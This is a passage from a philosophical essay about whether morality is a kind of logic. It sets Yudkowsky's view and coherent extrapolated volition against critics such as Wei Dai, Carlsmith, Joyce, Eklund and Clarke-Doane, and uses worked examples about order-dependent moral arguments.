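One reader suggested that Yudkowsky could accept a biological explanation of why we care about morality. Pigliucci didn't see how anyone who thought morality was entirely a matter of logic could accept one. Another reader compared morality to the numbers, whose essence second-order logic captures. Pigliucci answered that morality has no essence and is a contingent concept that applies to contingent beings.

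Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's restriction to beings like us suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. It could be a necessary truth that it is wrong for beings with certain needs and feelings to humiliate one another for pleasure, even though the existence of such beings is contingent. Pigliucci would then be right about why human nature matters to ethics, and Yudkowsky could still be right that the principle is a logical truth.

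Pigliucci also thought that LessWrong was too fond of algorithms, and correctly pointed out that no computer program can produce all and only the truths of number theory. This is awkward for Yudkowsky's analogy. The second-order axioms settle every question about numbers, but no procedure can answer them all. If morality is very much like arithmetic, some moral questions may have answers that nobody could ever work out, and the "fixed computation" of 2008 was the wrong name for what "right" refers to.

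The complaint about paperclips can be made more simply, without biology. We can derive 2 × 3 = 6 from the axioms of arithmetic, but nobody has written axioms for "better", so when Yudkowsky says that the function will rank life above paperclips, he is predicting its output rather than calculating it. The prediction is safe in one way, because most of us would reject any axioms that implied the opposite, just as mathematicians would have rejected axioms on which 2 + 2 was 5.

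The essay comes closest to a specification with a long list of things worth having for their own sake, which Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher William Frankena. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and adventure. But it has no weights, so a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether to spend its last million dollars on saving one life or on sparing a thousand people a year of pain.

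Yudkowsky answers that even a vague mental picture of "0, 1, 2, …" implies the axioms, and that we can recover them by asking questions about the picture. History supports him about numbers, since people did arithmetic for thousands of years before anyone wrote the axioms down. But those people could generally agree on their sums and check them by counting apples.

Suppose the logician in the dialogue asked what "wrong" means, and a speaker answered with the ten fixed points. The logician could describe two systems that include all ten, one that requires pushing the person in front of the trolley and one that forbids it. The speaker would have to add a rule to exclude one of them, and different speakers would add different rules.

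Without axioms, it is also hard to tell what kind of dispute people are having. Yudkowsky calls it an error to divide the pie equally when this would starve all three finders, but only by assuming that equal division doesn't follow from the proposer's axioms. If the proposer insists that it does, nobody can show her where her reasoning went wrong, a problem that Wei Dai raised on LessWrong later that month. She may have misapplied the function that the rest of us use or used a different one.

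## Whether moral reasoning gives one answer: the objection of 2012 and work since

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about decision theory on LessWrong, published *Morality Isn't Logical* in 2012, soon after Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that people who disagree about morality can't check their reasoning for the mistake, as two people can when they get different answers to a long multiplication. Every system of logic that he knew of had a notion of proof and a dependable way to check whether an argument was one. If the system is consistent, a correct proof guarantees that nobody can prove the opposite. He thought moral reasoning was more like literary criticism, which offers no such guarantee.

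As examples he linked to two older posts about how much large numbers of people should matter. To illustrate the problem with invented figures, suppose someone feels 1 unit of concern for one stranger in danger and 10 units for a million strangers. If she multiplies her concern for one stranger, a million strangers deserve a million units, so she cares far too little about the many. If she instead divides her concern for the million, each stranger deserves 0.00001 units, so she cares far too much about the one. Both arguments start from the same two feelings and require only consistency, and she can't use arithmetic to decide which feeling to correct.

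Dai therefore suspected that a person's moral conclusions might depend on her mood or the order in which she hears the arguments. He wrote that, for all anyone knows, someone thinking hard about fairness may just be taking a random walk from one conclusion to another.

One reader objected that moral arguments can be valid. If every lie is wrong and this would be a lie, then this would be wrong, whatever mood anyone is in. Another replied that literary critics can make valid arguments too. If authors who depict colonial alienation are post-utopians, and a certain author depicts it, then he is a post-utopian. But someone who dislikes the conclusion of a valid argument can reject a premise instead. Most people who are told that they mustn't lie to a terrorist about launch codes will give up the premise that every lie is wrong, and there is no agreed rule for when to do that and when to accept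 the conclusion. Mathematicians have occasionally dropped axioms too, but they mostly agree about when they have to.

### What Yudkowsky meant by "logical"

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at Yudkowsky's institute, thought the two men were using "logical" differently. On his reading, Yudkowsky applies it to any sufficiently careful reasoning about abstract things, which have no location. Bensinger divided the view into three theses. The semantic thesis is that precise versions of words like "fair" and "harm" are reasonable candidates for what those words refer to, much as a definition based on genomes would improve on our everyday idea of a dog. The metaphysical thesis is that these precise versions require nothing stranger than sets, functions and causes. The normative thesis is that it is useful to keep using moral terms once we have made them precise.

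Yudkowsky liked the division. Dai said he could think of no objection to the other two theses if he granted the semantic one. So they disagreed about whether any precise function comes close enough to what people mean by "right".

Bensinger compared our position to that of the Pythagoreans, followers of the Greek mathematician Pythagoras. They had no rigorous definition of number, may well have reached different answers in different moods, and split into warring camps over whether irrational numbers exist. Later mathematicians still made the subject rigorous. Dai replied that he had claimed only that nobody yet knows how to do careful moral reasoning and that it may turn out to be impossible. Decision theorists also lack the definition they are looking for, but they can reasonably expect it to be simple, and a definition of morality may not be.

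The history of numbers gives each of them some support. The Greeks could prove, from facts about odd and even numbers that nobody disputed, that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2. But they could not prove that the square root of 2 was a number. Mathematicians later extended the word "number" to cover it because that was useful. If philosophers make "fair" precise in the same way, they will end up with a definite function, but partly by choice. Dai made a related point when he said that the reasoning we use to make a concept precise differs from the reasoning we use about it afterwards.

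Yudkowsky conceded in the discussion that he had not given morality an effective description, meaning roughly one that someone could apply without relying on their own intuitions. When he argues about morality, he appeals to reasons for action that he hopes other people share, rather than deriving conclusions from axioms. But he claimed that these reasons do have an effective description, and that any idealised version of them would too.

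Dai asked whether Yudkowsky's claim that moral judgments are fixed logical facts meant only that an algorithm could describe how people think about morality. That would be true but too weak, since an algorithm could equally describe how people think about novels. If Yudkowsky meant that our reasons for action are the unknown axioms of a consistent system, he would be claiming more than anyone knows. Dai also asked what process was supposed to turn moral arguments and unstated reasons into a ranking of outcomes.

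A claim between these two would serve Yudkowsky's purpose, namely that any reasonable way of idealising a person's moral thinking would produce the same ranking. This could be true even if nobody wrote down an axiom, and it is not trivially true of every subject. One reader compared morality to a number on a note in a closed box, which can be there even if nobody can say what it is. That is a good answer to the complaint that we don't know what the moral function is, but Dai worried that there might be several such functions.

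Another reader suggested that moral thinking resembles guessing whether an unproved theorem is true. On this view, people reason uncertainly about a definite mathematical object, and the order of the arguments matters only because people are biased. Dai asked how we could define the object. We can't define it as whatever a person would say about it after hearing every argument, because once she realised this was the definition, she could say anything and be right. The reader admitted that hearing an argument might change someone's intuitions so much that she was no longer talking about the same thing, and found this worrying. Dai thought this was quite likely true of humans, and said nobody had done the work to rule it out.

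### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose a person has to rank plans for spending a grant on several villages. She gives each plan a score from 0 to 1 for how equally it treats the villages, and another for how much good it does in total. If *w* is the weight she gives to equality, a plan's overall score is

*w* × (equality) + (1 − *w*) × (total good).

At the start *w* is 0.5, and there are two arguments she hasn't heard. Argument A persuades only people whose weight is 0.5 or more, and moves their weight to 0.8. Argument B persuades only people whose weight is 0.5 or less, and moves their weight to 0.2. If she hears A first, her weight rises to 0.8 and B then has no effect. If she hears B first, her weight falls to 0.2 and A then has no effect.

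| Plan | Equality | Total good | Score if she hears A first | Score if she hears B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Most good | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Neglect | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In both cases she has heard both arguments, knows the same facts and has made no mistake in her reasoning. Neither argument can now change her view. But she ranks the even split first in one case and the plan that does the most good first in the other.

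Real arguments often seem to work like this. A story about a rich minority and a poor majority will strengthen the convictions of someone who already minds inequality, but may not move someone else. If A and B persuaded everybody, things would be worse, and closer to Dai's random walk, because her weight would depend on which argument she had heard last, and going over the other one again would change it back.

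This person reasons precisely enough that a computer could easily imitate her. But her conclusion depends on the order of the arguments as well as on the plans, while Yudkowsky takes "right" to be a function of the situation alone.

### What "right" would then refer to

Before she hears either argument, the person asks whether the even split is better than the plan that does the most good. On Yudkowsky's account, "better" refers to the extrapolation of the question she is already asking, but in this case that question has two extrapolations.

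Perhaps there is no fact of the matter. Many words have borderline cases like this. Few people think, for example, that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. But the lack of an answer is harder to accept about the villages, because her decision will leave people better or worse off.

A more careful answer says exactly how far the indeterminacy goes. Let *E* be the set of acceptable extrapolations, and let *M*ₑ be the ranking that results from extrapolation *e*. Then

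"*x* is better than *y*" is true if and only if *M*ₑ(*x*) > *M*ₑ(*y*) for every *e* in *E*.

The claim that *x* is better than *y* is true if *M*ₑ(*x*) > *M*ₑ(*y*) for every *e* in *E*, false if this holds for no *e* in *E*, and otherwise neither true nor false. Philosophers call this method supervaluation and often apply it to vague words. In the example, it is true that all the other plans are better than neglect, but neither true nor false that the even split is better than the plan that does most good. It is also true that one of those two plans is the best of the four, although it isn't true of either that it is the best.

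The person could instead choose a procedure for combining the extrapolations. If she averages the scores, the compromise gets 0.6 and each of the two plans above it in the table gets 0.5, so the compromise wins. Yet the compromise is not the best plan under either extrapolation. Averaging also gives the same scores she would have given at the start, when *w* was 0.5, so the two arguments have no effect on the result. She might reasonably prefer another procedure, such as first hearing the argument she expects to dislike. But choosing a procedure amounts to choosing between the villages, so it is a moral judgment too.

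Yudkowsky had accepted in 2008 that the order of the arguments might matter. In the discussion under *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he suggested a way to handle this that is close to the supervaluational answer. He was inclined to have a machine search all the ways of presenting the arguments, superpose the results, and count the agreement or disagreement among them as what the person wanted, rather than look for a single best path.

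A commenter asked which changes to a person would be allowed into the mixture, and whether lying dead and gradually decaying would count as coherent. The question is fair because the results depend on what *E* contains. If we add one extrapolation that ranks neglect first, it is no longer true that the other plans are better than neglect, and if we remove all but one extrapolation, every comparison becomes determinate. Somebody still has to decide which extrapolations are acceptable, so supervaluation doesn't avoid the moral judgment about procedures.

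### Coherent extrapolated volition

The idea of looking for agreement among extrapolations comes from Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a very powerful machine should do on humanity's behalf. In outline, the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that agree. Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how reliable such an extrapolation is.

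- **Spread** is how far a person's extrapolated wishes remain unpredictable. The person with the grant has spread, since she might end at either 0.8 or 0.2.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Someone is muddled if he wouldn't want a banana on being given one, but would complain if he didn't get one.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

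When people's future is unpredictable because they haven't yet made a decision, the machine should leave their options open and wait. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. In the case of the villages, it might veto neglect and let the person choose among the other plans.

The proposal doesn't require everyone to agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. This makes it more practical than the supervaluational rule, but someone has to decide how much strength and clarity should count.

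Yudkowsky gave some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes come from mistakes of fact or too little thought, and the extrapolation would remove those. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out, because enemies hate each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This second reason helps with feuds but not with the villages, because someone who wants an even split and someone who wants to do the most good may both love everyone there.

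He accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the machine should fail safely and not force an answer. He would let the machine try extrapolating further, or in one alternative order, but not search through many methods until one produced agreement. If several definitions of what people want each passed their own test, he would be content with any of them, as long as it led to a nice place to live.

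These are sensible rules for a machine, but they don't define "right". A machine can wait for people to make up their minds, but someone who asks today whether the even split is better wants to know what makes one answer true. In the same document, Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand unifying theory of morality for everyone to find, and wrote that we would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". This is hard to reconcile with his comparison of a moral thinker to an ordinary calculator, because the answer to 2 + 3 doesn't depend on a decision.

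### Full information and its critics

Philosophers who study well-being had met much the same problem in the 1990s, when they were discussing full-information theories. These theories hold that a person's good is, roughly, whatever she would choose for herself if she fully grasped her situation and the lives open to her, in imagination as well as intellectually (Norlin 1995). They concern a person's own good, not what is morally right, but they idealise her in a similar way.

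Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between very different lives, such as a religious and a secular one, or a life in the arts and one in business. Whichever life someone chooses, she will come to value some of what it offers. To weigh the two lives, she would have to compare what she would love and hate as two different people. According to Norlin, one of Rosati's arguments against full-information theories starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A fully informed adviser might have become so unlike her that it is unclear why the adviser's wishes should determine what is good for her.

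David Sobel had argued in 1994 that one person may not be able to know all these lives from the inside. Part of living in a closed religious community is not knowing what other lives are like, and someone who remembers those other lives can't experience that ignorance. If she tries the lives one after another, each will affect how she experiences the next, so the order matters again. If she forgets each life before starting another and then remembers them all at once, defenders of the theory have to explain why her reaction to so strange an experience should count. Sobel also thought that the limitations these theories remove help make us able to value things as we do.

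In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) applies similar worries to value in general. He discusses the view that something is valuable relative to an agent if and only if, and because, the agent would have certain attitudes to it after some process of idealisation. This view had been roughly his own best guess about metaethics.

Clippy is an easy case for this view. If its programmers wrote "maximise paperclips" in a particular place in its code, we can make it cleverer and better informed and check that the goal is still there. Carlsmith assumes that human beings have no such place, and that their desires, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together. Idealisation then has to make a coherent set of values out of the tangle, not just preserve an existing one. If he is right, human beings may lack the definite function that Clippy has.

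He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this must decide whether her idealised self would have read it. She may see it as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she would see it as an insight. Carlsmith considers three ways to settle such questions.

The first option is to choose a process of idealisation without consulting her values, for example by giving her all the facts. But she might reach different conclusions if she learned them in a different order, and if knowing some facts can't tell her what to want, as Hume thought, it is hard to see how knowing all of them could. The second is to use her present values. These may conflict about which process to use, as they do about other things, and relying on them would mean that nothing could show she was mistaken about how to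 idealise herself. The third is to use her idealised values, but we would already need a process of idealisation to find out what those were. Requiring that she approve of the process afterwards would not help, because a process that made her love paperclips could also make her grateful for it.

Carlsmith allows that many procedures may give the same result, or at least agree about a good deal. He doubts that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he thinks it would be a mistake for him to do so now. This is a relaxed version of the supervaluational rule. Where the idealised selves disagree, he thinks a person has to choose, and partly creates her values by choosing. A friend of his was distressed that the friend's own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self.

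This allows decisions that Yudkowsky's fixed question does not, but it also brings back the strange calculator, whose answer is correct because the calculator gave it. If her choice creates the standard, it is hard to see how she could choose wrongly. Carlsmith accepts that such choices are in a sense infallible, and admits he has not worked out how they differ from picking at random.

One reader of the essay thought we could still trust a series of small steps if, after taking each one, we approved the next. The series would begin with obvious improvements, such as removing the risk of extinction. He offered this as a rule of thumb, not a definition of "good". He added that even the simplest steps involve values, because a person isn't a coherent whole and different steps may favour different parts of her.

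### Whether human beings share one function

A person might have a single moral function without sharing it with anyone else. In the example of the villages, someone who starts with a weight of 0.6 will end at 0.8 whichever argument she hears first, because A persuades her and B never does. Someone who starts at 0.4 will end at 0.2 in either order. These two people will never agree about the even split, but they will agree that neglect is the worst option. So will everybody else who hears both arguments, since they all end at 0.8 or 0.2 and neglect comes last at both weights. People could share a function in this limited way, agreeing about terrible outcomes but not about how to trade one good against another.

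In 2004, Yudkowsky worried that people might differ deeply in what they value, and that perhaps only a fifth of humanity cares about being good to others, or would after extrapolation. The rest might then vote to let anyone with a powerful enough computer create innocent conscious beings and torture them.

Readers of *Morality Isn't Logical* had a milder disagreement about punishment. One said he sometimes wanted wrongdoers to suffer. When someone suggested that this was because punishment discourages cruelty, he replied that it was "just vengeance on my part". Another thought anyone's suffering was bad in itself, though punishment might be useful as a means. They planned a poll, and a third reader proposed adding an option for people who value retribution for its own sake but wish they didn't.

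No fact about deterrence would settle this, because the first reader's wish doesn't depend on deterrence. The extra option could matter more, because if most people who value vengeance would rather not value it, extrapolating them towards the people they wish they were might remove the disagreement. But Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires should win when it conflicts with an ordinary desire, since both are just desires. The option also wouldn't help with people who are happy to value vengeance.

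One way to test whether people share a function would be to give many people the same facts and arguments in random orders. If people who started with different views moved closer together whatever the order, that would be evidence for a shared function. It would be evidence of order dependence if people who started with similar views moved apart. Present opinions are weak evidence, because people who disagree now may have different information, and people who agree may never have heard the argument that would divide them.

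Psychologists and philosophers have done a small part of this. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. This is evidence that training in ethics does not remove such effects. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after years of reflection, when people could notice the effect and try to correct for it.

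Evolution gives some reason to expect agreement, since humans have a common ancestry and similar brains. But another reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people use morality to attack rivals and gain status as well as to cooperate. Suppose natural selection gave everyone the same tendency to favour their own side. Two enemies would then share a function that takes in a person and an outcome, but it would rank outcomes differently for each of them. Yudkowsky needs people to share a ranking of outcomes, which similar brains would not guarantee.

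## Why this function rather than another: the later debate, to 2026

Even if everyone shared one ranking of outcomes, the moral function *M*, and "right" referred to it, countless other rankings would exist in the same sense. One ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, and another matches *M* except on who gets the last ventilator in a hospital. Since all of them are logical entities, a person can accept everything Yudkowsky says about the word "right" and still ask why she should act on *M*. She could answer that acting on *M* is right, which is true on his account, but this means only that *M* ranks acting on *M* first, and the paperclip ranking likewise ranks acting on the paperclip ranking first.

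### Warmth after physics

Yudkowsky's fullest answer is in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. The article is undated, though he wrote for Arbital in the mid-2010s. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent with one prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Yudkowsky doesn't think human preferences are that tidy. By "rescuing" the function, he means that when we learn what something is made of, we should by default keep valuing it as before.

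He imagines that human beings value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm rather than just to feel warm in a cold one. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing moving particles doesn't feel warm, however fast they move, and some people despair. They say that heat doesn't exist and that the warmth we feel in hot water is an illusion produced by our nerves.

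Yudkowsky replies that the water really is hot. Heat turned out to be the motion of particles, so a pan of fast-moving particles has the heat she wanted, not a substitute. Her feelings attach to the picture of the world she was born with, and there was no reason to expect them to attach automatically to the one she learned from physics. He suggests she make a habit of imagining warmth whenever she imagines fast particles.

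The people who despair also assume, without saying so, that only the basic ingredients of the universe are worth caring about. This is a claim about value, and physics doesn't establish it by showing that heat isn't one of those ingredients. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they conclude that happiness is pointless because it is just neurons firing, or that nothing is right because rightness isn't a basic property.

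Heat is a convenient example because moving particles do what heat does, such as melting ice and warming whatever they touch. Yudkowsky admits that the rescue would be harder if people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as one thing. They might go on valuing both, or change how they felt about one. Rightness may well be more like the harder case. If a person's moral thinking could settle on several different rankings, knowing what rightness is made of won't tell her which one to keep.

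### Three agents

The article compares three agents. The first loves warmth, has just learned the physics, and is confused about what to feel. The second has lost every feeling about warmth and doesn't want any back. The third feels about moving particles exactly as people used to feel about warmth.

The confused agent wants to stop being confused, and it could do so by becoming like either of the others. The indifferent agent is consistent because its function scores every outcome 0, so it can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The agent that values moving particles is consistent too, and each of them would refuse to turn into the other, much as Clippy refuses the pill. So a desire for consistency gives the confused agent no reason to prefer one to the other. No argument for warmth would move the indifferent agent, but that isn't a reason to become like it, because the agent that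 still values warmth would be just as unmoved by arguments against it.

Yudkowsky calls his advice normative because no description of the universe implies that we should go on valuing warmth. He appeals instead to the feelings of people who are still confused, most of whom would rather not end up caring about nothing. He adds that we may be lucky that we can't rewrite our own minds, because someone half persuaded that indifference is the ideal still has her old feelings, which may yet change her mind.

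He admits that the advice is also circular in a way. It says that we should rescue our concepts, and "should" is itself one of the concepts that may need rescuing. He prefers to call this self-consistent, because we should rescue our concepts both in the ordinary, unexamined sense of "should" and in the clearer sense we have afterwards.

The approval afterwards provides little support, because the indifferent agent would approve of its own condition too. Almost all the support comes from the first appeal, to what a person cares about before she has any theory. That appeal isn't circular, and it gives someone who already cares about other people a good reason not to stop just because she has learned some physics or philosophy. But it gives no reason to an agent that never cared, and some philosophers think a moral reason must be a reason for such an agent too.

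### Mackie, Joyce and the hunter-gatherer

J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), argued that ordinary moral judgments claim a kind of authority that nothing has. If anything were objectively good, he thought, anyone who knew about it would be moved to pursue it, whatever else they wanted. Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), put the point in terms of reasons. When we say that a murderer ought not to kill, we don't take it back on learning that killing suits him. According to Joyce, we are implying that the murderer has a reason not to kill, regardless of his desires, and Joyce thinks there are no such reasons.

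Joyce compares moral words to the Polynesian word *tapu*. People who called a thing *tapu* meant, among other things, that it carried an invisible pollution that could spread by touch. No such pollution exists, so nothing is *tapu*, and it would be odd to say that the word really meant "unhygienic". If authority over every rational agent is just as central to "wrong", then moral words don't refer to *M*, even if it matches our verdicts in every case. *M* lacks that authority, since ranking melting down the hospital last gives Clippy no reason to stop.

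Yudkowsky accepts that many people like the idea of such authority once somebody explains it to them, but he thinks it unfair to say that they were demanding it all along. A hunter-gatherer who has never debated metaethics has no commitment either way. He says that if people grew up believing that their sense of rightness corresponded to a certain logical function, they would find this natural and not at all disappointing.

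This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on what people say after hearing the theory, but Joyce relies more on how people use the words, and a practice can commit people to something they have never put into words. Yudkowsky argues similarly that a vague picture of the numbers "0, 1, 2, …" already implies the axioms. Still, the practice Joyce describes fits *M* rather well. We go on calling the murder wrong when the murderer doesn't care, and *M*'s verdict doesn't depend on whether he cares either. Ordinary usage makes it much less clear whether we are also saying that he has a reason to stop.

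Yudkowsky uses abandoned theories to show why this matters. Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric made warm things good. When she learns that caloric doesn't exist, she needn't look for the most similar thing in nature, such as electricity. She can go back to the liking for warmth she had before she heard of caloric. Yudkowsky recommends the same to someone who thought goodness was whatever God wants and no longer believes in God.

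But he also imagines aliens who are born feeling that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are therefore right. If they come to doubt that she knows everything, they have no earlier feeling to go back to. They could obey a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build a better one. We can drop universal authority without loss if it is like caloric, but if it is like the queen's omniscience, then *M* is a substitute, and we have to decide whether it is good enough to still be called "right".

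### Whether to keep the words

Philosophers increasingly treat that decision as a separate question. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, distinguish metaethics, which describes how actual moral thought and talk work, from conceptual ethics, which asks which words and concepts we should use. Error theory belongs to metaethics, so someone who accepts it still has to decide what to do with moral language. She could abandon it, as chemists abandoned talk of phlogiston. She could keep it despite the error, because it helps people deliberate and coordinate. Or she could revise or replace it, for instance by treating morality as a useful fiction, which is roughly what Joyce recommends.

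Given this distinction, Joyce can be right about what "wrong" means now and Yudkowsky about what we should mean by it in future. *Rescuing the utility function* is easier to defend as advice about what to mean than as a report of what everybody has always meant. But if Yudkowsky defended his view as advice, he could no longer say, as he did in 2008 and 2012, that "right" already refers to *M*.

But conceptual ethics has its own circularity problem, because we need some standard to judge which moral concepts to use. McPherson and Plunkett think there are strong reasons to appeal to standards with real authority, but some error theorists deny that any standard has such authority.

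### A community with another "ought"

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund raises a problem that remains even if nothing is wrong with our word "ought". He uses the term "normative role" for whatever distinguishes the use of normative words from that of other words, such as their part in guiding action. He imagines a community whose word "ought*" has the same normative role as our "ought" but applies to different acts.

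Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator, which we ought to give to the sickest patient but "ought*" to give to whoever will be most useful to society. Everyone knows all the facts about both words. This case resembles Moral Twin Earth, but the argument there was about whether the two peoples disagree. Eklund supposes that their words refer to different properties and asks what this implies about our own words.

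| What we can truly say | What they can truly say |
|---|---|
| We ought to treat the sickest patient | We ought* to treat the most useful patient |
| There is most reason to do what we ought | There is most reason* to do what we ought* |
| Their policy is unjust | Your policy is unjust* |

Whatever we say against beings who follow a different function, they can say something equally true against us. Tristram McPherson called this an "alarming symmetry". His review of the book points out a disturbing consequence, which is that all our moral beliefs might be true, and we might act on every one, yet still be getting things wrong in some important sense.

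The problem is most serious for people Eklund calls ardent realists, who think that reality itself favours some acts over others. Eklund's *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026) explains that they need to say our concepts are privileged in some way, which leads to a dilemma. If "privileged" is a normative word, meaning perhaps that we ought to use these concepts, the other community can say that theirs are privileged*. If it is a descriptive word, it doesn't seem to address our question. Even if our concept picked out a more fundamental feature of the universe than theirs does, we could still ask why that should decide who gets the ventilator.

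Ardent realists could instead deny that such a community is possible, by arguing that any word with the role of "ought" must refer to the same property. Eklund thinks this is their most promising reply, though he is sceptical of it. On leading theories, reference also depends on other factors, such as what causes us to use a word or the shared beliefs that Jackson relied on. It is also mysterious how a role in guiding action could pick out one property. Even if it could, a stranger community might use a system of concepts with no counterpart to "ought", as Clippy arguably does, and we could still ask which system to use.

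### Replies to Eklund

Bykvist and Olson (2019), in *Matti Eklund, Choosing Normative Concepts*, doubt that the other community has a concept of rightness. If everything it calls right* is something we know to be wrong, it seems to be talking about something else. Eklund (2019), in *Reply to Bykvist and Olson*, answers that it doesn't matter what we call the concept. If the two words have the same role but apply to different acts, something besides the role must account for the difference. This may be, for example, a fact about causes, which seems to have no moral importance. Eklund therefore asks why we should think our word has more authority.

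His answer fits Yudkowsky's theory well, which is awkward for Yudkowsky. The history of human brains and human arguments makes "right" refer to *M* rather than to the ranking that differs over the ventilator, and Yudkowsky agrees that this history doesn't justify *M*.

*Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), a review in the *Philosophical Review*, suggests that ardent realists should look to how we experience normative thoughts, as guidance with built-in authority. But unless the roles of "ought" and "ought*" differ in this respect, users of "ought*" would experience their thoughts the same way. McPherson complains that the book dismisses the appeal to normative properties in a single paragraph and never says much about what a normative role is. This is a real weakness, because if we don't know what a role includes, it is hard to tell whether it could fix reference.

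Camil Golub replied in 2022 on behalf of expressivism. He argued that if the two concepts are too different to compete, we can ignore the other one. If they do compete, whose use is correct is itself a normative question, and we can argue in the ordinary way that our claims are true and theirs are false. Eklund asks what would make this the case. If the answer is just how the world is, any realist could say the same, and expressivism has added nothing. If it is the role of the word, the earlier doubts apply again.

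None of this refutes Yudkowsky, because he isn't an ardent realist. He could agree with Eklund that a "mere realist", who claims only that some normative judgments are objectively true, can accept the symmetry, and that there may be no further question about which concepts are privileged.

### Knowing everything and still having to choose

Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, reaches a similar problem from mathematics in *Objectivity and Evaluation*. The paper begins with Euclid's parallel postulate, which says that if two straight lines cross a third and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180°, the two lines meet on that side. This is true in Euclid's geometry but can fail in hyperbolic geometry. Physicists can investigate which geometry fits actual space, but few people now think there is a further question about which is true as pure mathematics,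 since each correctly describes its own kind of space.

This pluralism helps to explain how we can know about abstract things that never affect us. If we had adopted different axioms, we would have been right about a different structure. Yudkowsky explains moral knowledge in a similar way. If "right" refers to whichever function our concerns have picked out, we can know what is right without evolution having led us, by a remarkable coincidence, to the one true moral function.

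In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Clarke-Doane argues that this solution is far less satisfying in ethics. A geometer can stop worrying once she learns that the postulate holds in one kind of space and fails in another. But if a doctor with only one ventilator learns that she ought to treat one patient and ought* to treat another, she still has to decide which of them gets it.

1. For any kind of "ought", there is an alternative, such as "ought*", and there are facts about both.
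2. Someone could know all these facts and still be deciding whether to do what she ought or what she ought*.
3. So the facts, even the normative ones, don't settle what to do.

Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, calls this a radicalisation of Moore's open question argument. Moore thought we could know all the natural facts and still ask what is good, while Clarke-Doane thinks we could know what is good and still ask whether to do it. He concludes that realism and objectivity, which most philosophers treat as the same thing, are in tension. Questions about parallel lines have mind-independent answers, but two geometers who seem to disagree about them may both be right. Two doctors who disagree about which patient should get the only ventilator can't both act on their answers, and he thinks this is because their question isn't about a fact.

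Yudkowsky usually compares morality with arithmetic. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) says his own position partly vindicates the mathematician Leopold Kronecker, since it holds that there is a unique set of integers but many variations on other structures. So arithmetic is the exception. Geometry is a better comparison for morality, because other geometries are as good as Euclid's in their own terms, and the ranking by paperclips is likewise a perfectly good ranking.

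One reply to Clarke-Doane is that, if motivational internalism is true, the question can't be completely open for someone who sincerely accepts that she ought to do something. Yudkowsky can't easily use this reply, because he thinks an agent could know exactly what is right and not be moved. The reply also leaves her free to wonder whether to go on being moved in that way.

Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* suggests that one community's words may pick out more natural properties than the other's. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a handout for a philosophy conference, Clarke-Doane accepts this as far as it goes, but says that the underlying problem is about action, not truth or reference. Eklund raises a different doubt. "What to do" may be only another way of saying "what I ought to do", in which case there is no extra question. Or it may have an alternative of its own,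 "what to do*", in which case the regress continues.

Clarke-Doane's preferred interpretation avoids both possibilities by treating the last question as a request for a decision. Yudkowsky should be comfortable with this, because he argued in 2008 that no belief can move a mind without a process that acts on the belief, and so he never expected the facts to settle what anyone does. A person who cares about the sickest patient will treat her, and needn't first prove that this is the correct thing to care about. But if Clarke-Doane is right, calling moral truths logical doesn't help answer the practical question, and the objection that began this debate has no answer of the kind its proponents wanted.

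### How much there is to find out

How much anyone has to decide depends on which normative facts exist. Wei Dai's 2014 LessWrong post *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists the options.

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most advanced civilisations discover them and come to share similar values.
2. There are such facts, but they move only part of each mind, so most beings end up with some shared moral values and some values of their own.
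3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn a muddle of emotions and intuitions into coherent preferences.
4. There are no facts of that kind either, but each person's reflection would eventually settle on one answer.
5. A person's reflection needn't settle on one answer, though there are still facts about what is rational for an agent with definite values.
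6. There are no normative facts at all, not even about rationality.

Yudkowsky rejects the first. His account needs something like the fourth, and also needs different people to reach much the same conclusions on reflection. The story of the three agents is evidence against one version of the third, since it shows that consistency doesn't determine how to resolve a muddle, although some other fact might. The fifth is Dai's own worry about moral arguments that lead in different directions.

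### Choosing values for other people

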